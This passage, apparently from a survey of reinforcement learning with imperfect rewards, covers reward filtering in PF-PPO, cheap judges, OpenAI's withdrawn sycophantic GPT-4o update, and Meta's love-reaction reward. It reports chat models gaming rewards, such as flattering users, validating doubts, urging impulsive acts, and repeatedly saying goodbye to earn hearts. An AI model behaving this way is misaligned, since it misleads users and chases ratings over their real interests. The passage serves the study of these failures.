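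Their method, PF-PPO, samples several answers to each prompt, ranks them by reward and trains on only some of them. The "best-random" version keeps the top answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. "Best-worst" keeps the top or the bottom answer with equal probability, and "best-of-N" keeps only the top one. The researchers used $R^2$ to predict which version would work. Here $R^2$ is the share of variation in actual correctness that the reward explains, after averaging over answers with similar rewards. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two programming benchmarks.

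| Training answers | $R^2$ | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | – | 78.1 | 25.2 |
| Several per prompt, all kept | 0.886 | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 82.9 | 33.0 |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8 | 16.8 |

On LeetCode, more than half of best-random's lead over ordinary PPO came from using several answers per prompt, and the rest came from the filter. Keeping only the top answers worked badly, probably because the policy also needs examples of what to avoid.

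It is unclear whether the filter works by removing noise. The filter also helped when the reward was an exact check of the final answer, raising accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% on one set of mathematics problems and from 90.8% to 91.2% on another. An exact check has no unreliable middle range, so some of the benefit must have another cause, such as stronger contrast between the training answers.

Filtering by rank could also worsen a systematic error. If the reward model overrates a phrase so much that an answer containing it ranks first, best-random keeps that answer half the time, compared with one time in eight for random selection from a group of eight. Choosing the filter by $R^2$ requires knowing the actual quality of a sample of answers, just as noise correction requires labelled examples.

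Zhang, Shen and colleagues also trained a single model on a wider range of tasks. PF-PPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points on instruction following and 1.9 on factual knowledge, but made almost no difference on programming. All these tasks still had a way to check whether an answer was correct.

### How far the results apply to open-ended answers

For the necklace question, $p$ and $n$ have no clear meaning, because neither answer is wrong. Researchers can still add random noise to a reward model's scores. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) did this with normally distributed noise and a training method other than PPO. The policy's win rates, as judged by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, fell only gradually. This is an easy test, because noise that averages zero leaves each answer's expected score unchanged. A learned reward model's systematic errors, such as a bias towards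 length, don't average out.

Most of the evidence on noisy rewards also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, came closer to open-ended use by comparing judges that made natural errors, instead of adding flips. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as the judges that applied the rubrics. They used three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to measure the judges' accuracy and score the trained policies.

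A judge's agreement with these three only partly predicted how good a policy it would train. On the medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, trained a policy that scored 0.45. Averaged over all the tasks, Gemma's policies came within 0.01 of the best ones, and its grading cost about 99% less than the strong models' would have.

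Training with LFM2 24B as the judge improved the 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard medical questions but left the 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting point. Of the judges the paper highlights, LFM2 24B agreed least with the strong models. Qwen3 8B agreed with them about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard medical questions, with an F1 score of 0.76 for both, yet the policy collapsed when Qwen3 8B judged its own answers. Random errors at the same rate would not explain such different results. The study doesn't identify which errors caused the collapse. Because the same three models set the standard for both the judges and the policies, it could also miss any bias those models share with a judge.

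## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A company that trains a commercial chatbot has no error-free reward to check its training reward against, so it has to judge each new version by test scores, user reactions and staff opinions. In April 2025, most of this evidence favoured an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later because its answers were too sycophantic.

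The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users who need correction. OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

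Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. The company explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

### The added reward signal

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

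OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

OpenAI did not publish the reward models, their weights, or a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The posts don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the episode provides no evidence about PPO. It resembles overoptimisation, but confirming this would require a gold reward for the run, and nobody has published one.

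### The weight of each reward

A common way to combine rewards is to add them up with weights. With a main reward and a reward based on user ratings, the total is

$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{main}}(x,y)+w\,r_{\text{user}}(x,y).$$

Suppose the policy can give the cafe's would-be owner either a candid reply or a flattering one, and initially gives each half the time. The main reward is 0.6 higher for the candid reply, and the user reward is 1.0 higher for the flattering one. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy depends on $w$ as follows.

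| Weight $w$ | Candid reply's lead in total reward | Share of candid replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 27% |

Both reward models could be perfectly accurate in every row, the main one at identifying the better advice and the other at predicting which reply users will rate more highly. Accuracy is measured against each model's own labels, so it can't be used to choose $w$. The weight also has no fixed meaning, because doubling the user reward's scores has the same effect as doubling $w$.

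The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. If the candid reply starts with a lead of 0.5 and each of three changes reduces it by 0.2, any one change alone still leaves 95% of replies candid, but all three together leave only 27%. The effects of OpenAI's changes may not have simply added together, but testing many adjustments independently before merging them, as OpenAI does, carries this risk.

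### What a rating leaves out

Users rate a reply soon after reading it, so the rating doesn't reflect what happens later. Someone who describes an idea for a cafe may enjoy the encouragement and press thumbs-up, then lose money a year later. The same person might have said beforehand that they wanted honest criticism, so even a sincere rating can differ from what they would want on reflection. This problem differs from annotator disagreement because it can arise with only one person.

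*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The share of positive ratings was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. It was well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's judgement or sent messages it had written, and they often expressed regret in these cases. Ratings apparently reflect only the harm that users have noticed. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a different reply.

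Researchers dispute how strongly people prefer agreement in general. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of human preference judgements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three public datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable |
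|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. The result evidently depends on who votes and what they are asked to judge, and none of these datasets contains ChatGPT's ratings.

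Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a policy trains on it, as in the example of the 60/40 split over the necklace answers. The split was almost the same in HH-RLHF, where the more agreeable reply won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from the company's chatbot to predict whether users would add a heart, called a love reaction. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on live users. Only the weight on this reward differed between the versions, which all used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

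| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy learned to use this, and at the highest weight on love reactions, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Safety scores also fell.

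Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions during live tests. But none of those versions had been trained on the love reward, and predicting users' reactions accurately did not make those reactions a sufficient goal. Han and colleagues controlled the side effects by trying several weights for the love reward and reading the replies. They also suggest rewarding love reactions only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, which would replace the weight with a threshold that someone would still have to choose. Their training method repeatedly selected the best of four answers, so this experiment isn't evidence about PPO either.

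### Sycophancy without user ratings

Grading rubrics, like user ratings, can also be a source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because a judge applying them was likely to favour sycophantic answers. They then had a language model write grading rubrics for these values. They didn't ask for rubrics that rewarded agreement, but the one for social harmony included an instruction to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

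The researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each rubric and, separately, on a rubric that rewarded the opposite value. After 10 steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite rubrics. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points, and it went in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, but it shows that a judge meant to reward kindness can also reward agreement, so removing the thumbs ratings would not necessarily remove the problem.

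Memory may also contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o mini. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't indicate how much ChatGPT's memory contributed in April.

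### What each check found before release

The table combines OpenAI's account with that of Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Good enough for the shortlist |
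| A/B test, with some users on the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred the update and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model, judged by experience and taste | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it required for release measured this. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

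The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. If users overrate flattery, that error raises both the training reward and the test result. The same problem arises when a gold judge shares a small judge's weaknesses. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their unease was more informative than another favourable user metric would have been.

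The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI writes that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

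The version that OpenAI restored had the same problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compared the April update with its predecessor would have compared it with a model that was already too flattering.

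### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. It also intended to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. That could reduce reliance on first impressions, but satisfaction months later is harder to attribute to any single reply.

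For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI went further and used a sycophancy score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two sets of results agree well. But the card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, both could contain the same errors.

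Reducing sycophancy can also make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios and 0.9% of the support scenarios. With an instruction to put accuracy first, it failed 3.1% and 15.5%. All eight models failed to give deserved support more often with this instruction. In a release test that measures only sycophancy, the instruction would look like a clear success.

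Of the sycophancy failures that *FIGS* identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test built from single questions would miss most of them.

### Forecasting behaviour after release

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, which it describes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. These tests check for replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied whether tests like these predict how a model behaves after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the next model write a new one. A language model then counted undesirable replies of 20 kinds, and the researchers compared these counts with the rates after release.

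OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for types of prohibited content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

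The method did worse on the two categories most similar to the April 2025 episode. The table shows replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

| Category | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Both forecasts were below the previous model's rate, but the actual rates were above it. The simulation replaces only one reply, so it can't reproduce a relationship that develops between user and model over several turns. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

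Sycophancy wasn't among the 20 categories. Replaying conversations with the April update might have exposed its flattery, because the method doesn't depend on whether users liked the replies. But someone would have had to either tell the grader to count flattery or notice it when reading the results.
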